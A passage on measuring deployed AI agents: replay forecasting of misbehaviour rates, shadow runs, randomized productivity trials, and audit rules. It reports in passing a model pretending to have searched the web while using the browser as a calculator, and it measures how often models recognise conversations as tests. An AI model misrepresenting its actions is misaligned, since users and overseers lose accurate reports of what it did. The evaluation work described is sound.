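*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) used replay to forecast how often OpenAI's models would misbehave. As in the realistic tests described earlier, the new model continued real conversations. It wrote the next reply in ChatGPT conversations with an earlier model, and a language-model grader labelled the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. After release, the researchers applied the same grader to the new model's real conversations. For GPT-5.4, they fixed their forecasts before looking at the real rates, although they had updated the method after the model's release.

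For kinds of misbehaviour whose rate changed by at least half, replay correctly predicted the direction of the change 84% of the time. In the 13 cases where both replay and a set of deliberately difficult prompts applied, replay was right in 12 and the prompts in seven. Compared with simply predicting that every rate would stay the same, replay was closer for 11 of the 20 kinds, but it did no better overall on the statistical test chosen beforehand.

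A model asked to pick out tests classified 5.1% of the replayed conversations as tests, about the same as the 5.4% for real conversations. For conventional evaluations, the figure was at least 98.9%.

The worst forecast was for the model's habit of using the browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched the web. Replay predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 35.2. Williams and colleagues traced most of their largest errors to differences between the replay software and the real product, rather than to changes in what users asked. With a perfect copy of the product, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21. An evaluator can check for such differences before release by replaying the current model on its own conversations and comparing the results with its known rates.

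Replay is harder when the agent uses tools. *Reasoning Provenance for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) distinguishes replay with recorded tool outputs from replay on live systems. Recorded outputs don't cover calls the old agent never made, and live systems have changed since the original task. Williams and colleagues instead had a language model imitate the tools in coding sessions by OpenAI staff. When a second model compared real and imitated sessions in pairs, it at first chose the imitation as real only 11.6% of the time. This rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing, once the imitating model had the original session, the code from that date, past tool replies and read-only network access.

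Outsiders rarely have private records, so Williams and colleagues also tried WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024. Forecasts based on WildChat were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for those based on recent private data. OpenAI notes that people who volunteer to share their chats may avoid sensitive subjects. Private records are selective too. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) points out that these records omit work that staff diverted or rejected before it reached the system, and recommends recording why each item went where it did.

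### Running beside staff

In a shadow run, the agent works on requests as they arrive, but it can't change any records and staff don't see its answers. Suppose the electricity supplier's agent and staff independently correct 400 bills and reach the same result on 340. Reviewers examine the other 60 without knowing who produced which version, and find that staff were right on 45 and the agent on 15. The agent was wrong on at least 45 of the 400 bills, or about 11%. The true figure is higher if the agent and staff made the same mistake on any of the 340, so the reviewers should also check a random sample of those.

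This works well for a corrected bill, which is a single product, but less well for a conversation, because the customer answers the staff member and the agent never has to deal with the consequences of its own question.

### Random assignment and the tasks people hold back

Randomly assigning when people can use an agent shows its effect on their work. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial, run from February to June 2025, in which 16 developers completed 246 real tasks in projects they knew well. A simulated coin flip decided whether they could use AI on each task. The developers expected AI to reduce their time by 24% and afterwards believed it had reduced it by 20%, but tasks took 19% longer with AI, with an interval from 2% to 39%.

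The result is consistent with benchmark scores of the time, when leading models solved 40% to 52% of SWE-bench Verified without help. An agent can solve half the tasks alone and still slow down an expert who has to check its work. The trial also gives good reason to distrust people's impressions of their own speed. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), Anthropic's staff estimated in informal polls that the company's latest model let them work up to 12 times faster, and METR considered those answers very weak evidence.

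METR (2026) began a second trial in August 2025, with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. The ten developers from the first trial took 18% less time with AI (interval from 38% less to 9% more). The 47 new developers took 4% less (interval from 15% less to 9% more).

METR regards these figures as unreliable and thinks the true speed-up was probably larger. Some developers refused to take part because they didn't want to work without AI, and 30% to 50% of participants said they had held back tasks for the same reason. Lower pay, $50 an hour instead of $150, probably made this worse. Developers who ran several agents at once also struggled to say how long each task had taken. A reanalysis, *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, estimated speed-ups from 5% to 25%, depending on the tasks and developers.

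A trial can miss much of the time AI saves if developers withhold the tasks where it helps most. Suppose AI cuts the time needed by 60% on one task in five and by 10% on the rest, which averages to 20% if all tasks are equally long. If developers withhold every task in the first group, the trial measures a saving of 10%, however many tasks it includes.

The supplier can avoid this by randomly assigning customers' requests to the agent or to staff as they arrive. Customers assigned to the agent who insist on speaking to a person should still count in the agent's group, because removing them would leave the agent with the easier customers. If staff resolve 90% of requests, about 680 requests per group give an 80% chance of detecting a drop to 85% at the 5% significance level. The supplier shouldn't stop the test as soon as a difference becomes significant, because five evenly spaced checks,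 each at the 5% level, raise the chance of a false alarm to about 14%.

### More code, but few more releases

Once an agent is in general use, the available data are mostly records of activity. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) studied more than 100,000 GitHub developers, comparing those who adopted AI tools with similar developers before and after adoption. Commits rose by 40% with autocomplete, by 140% once developers also had interactive agents, and by 180% with autonomous agents. Releases rose by only 30%, according to a summary by MIT Sloan. In four app marketplaces, Demirer and colleagues found moderately more new apps but no increase in total usage.

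They attribute the difference to the human work that remains between writing code and releasing it. They estimate the elasticity of substitution between AI and human effort, which measures how easily one can replace the other, at 0.25. At zero, neither could replace the other at all. A simple model with equal weights, chosen here for illustration, shows what this implies. If $A$ is the work done with AI and $H$ the human work, output is

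$$Y = \left(\tfrac{1}{2}A^{-3} + \tfrac{1}{2}H^{-3}\right)^{-1/3}$$

where the exponent −3 comes from (0.25 − 1)/0.25. Multiplying $A$ by 2.8, a rise of 180%, raises output by 24% if human work stays the same. Even unlimited AI work would raise it by only 26%.

A Harvard study of more than 700 companies suggests that code review is the bottleneck. According to UA.News' *AI agents increased code volume, not software releases*, Fiona Chen and James Stratton found that lines of code rose by 30% after companies introduced agents, but the rate at which they closed planned work items didn't change significantly. Changes took 49% longer to go from proposal to merge, and reviewers requested corrections almost twice as often. The title of *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026), a longitudinal study of a company with a "2x mandate", describes the same problem.

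These studies mainly measure whether organizations can use the output. The extra corrections may also mean that agents' code falls below reviewers' standards, but an evaluator can't use either result to work out how many points to take off a benchmark score.

A rising merge rate is also hard to interpret, because it could mean that patches are better or that reviewers are checking less. In open-source AI projects, *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found that people reviewed proposed changes less often when AI had helped to write them, by a median of 8.1 points. The gap disappeared after weighting by contributor, so a few heavy users may account for it. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites research in which human reviewers needed 11.8% more rounds of review for AI-generated code.

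Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, warns that this doesn't mean eight times as much research. He estimates that coding agents more than doubled researchers' output, though some of his colleagues disagree. His estimate holds only if the new code is as good and concise as the old.

The supplier should audit a random sample of conversations as well as counting complaints, since customers only complain about errors they notice. Suppose serious errors normally occur in 2% of conversations, and staff read 200 conversations a week. A rule to pause the agent if they find ten or more serious errors in a week would cause a false alarm in fewer than one week in a hundred. If the error rate rose to 8%, the rule would have about a 96% chance of triggering in the first week. If staff also keep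 handling a small random share of requests, their results help the supplier tell whether the agent or the customers have changed. For rare, severe failures, Princeton University recommends structured incident reports like those in aviation.

### Does a higher score predict better results?

Predictive validity is how well scores from before release predict results in use. To measure it, an evaluator needs several agents, or several versions of one agent. The evaluator records a prediction for each, then measures them all in use with the same kinds of requests, the same staff and the same standard of success. Suppose a company does this with five agents:

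| Agent | Benchmark score | Success in use |
|---|---|---|
| A | 82% | 47% |
| B | 76% | 45% |
| C | 71% | 40% |
| D | 65% | 36% |
| E | 58% | 33% |

The order is the same in both columns, so the rank correlation is 1. But rank correlation ignores the size of the numbers, so it misses that the scores are 30 points too high on average. The scores would help the company choose an agent but would mislead it about whether that agent could work alone. A straight line fitted to the five results rises by 0.62 points of success in real use for each point of score. The company can use that line to predict a sixth agent's success, then check the prediction.

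The replay study also found a high correlation, despite the 21-fold error for the calculator habit. Across 60 pairs of a model and a kind of misbehaviour, the correlation between the logarithms of the forecast and real rates was 0.91. Some kinds of misbehaviour are hundreds of times as common as others, so even a rough forecast can separate common from rare. Dividing every forecast by ten would leave the correlation at 0.91.

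A correlation computed from only a few agents is uncertain. With five agents, a Pearson correlation of 0.8 has a 95% interval from about −0.28 to 0.99. With 20, the interval runs from 0.55 to 0.92. These intervals assume that the agents are independent, but successive versions of one model are not.

Companies also tend to release only the agents that score well, so nobody learns how the others would have done. If $r$ is the correlation among all agents and $u$ is the standard deviation of the released agents' scores divided by that of all agents, the correlation among the released ones is

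$$r' = \frac{ru}{\sqrt{1 - r^2 + r^2u^2}}$$

If scores are normally distributed, releasing only the agents above the average reduces the standard deviation of scores to about 0.60 of its value among all tested agents, and a correlation of 0.8 between scores and success in use falls to 0.63. This calculation assumes a straight-line relationship with the same scatter at every score. Selective task assignment can also weaken the correlation, because a weak agent given only easy requests may succeed as often in use as a strong one.

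### How long field results last

Despite these gaps, a company has reason not to rely on field results alone, because they age quickly. METR's first trial mainly used Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet. One participant wrote in *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study* of being struck by how much models had improved since February. METR thinks AI was speeding developers up more by early 2026.

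The maintainer study is also dated, since its newest model is Claude Sonnet 4.5. Acceptance by maintainers rose more slowly than test scores, by 9.6 points a year, which would suggest a widening gap. When only the leading models of each period are included, the difference is 4.1 points with a standard error of 12.1, so these data can't show whether the gap is larger or smaller for today's agents.

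Field trials also measure how people and tools perform together. Only 44% of the developers in METR's first trial had previously used Cursor, its main AI tool. The result is useful to a company with a similar team, but a team with more practice might do better with the same agent. A newer agent can also look worse than it is if staff keep giving it the short, simple tasks that suited the old one, or if they can't review its work any faster.

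Each time the agent changes, the company can repeat the cheaper checks by replaying the same set of past requests and having experts review about 100 of the passes. It needs to repeat the random trial only when those results change substantially or when staff start using the agent for different work.
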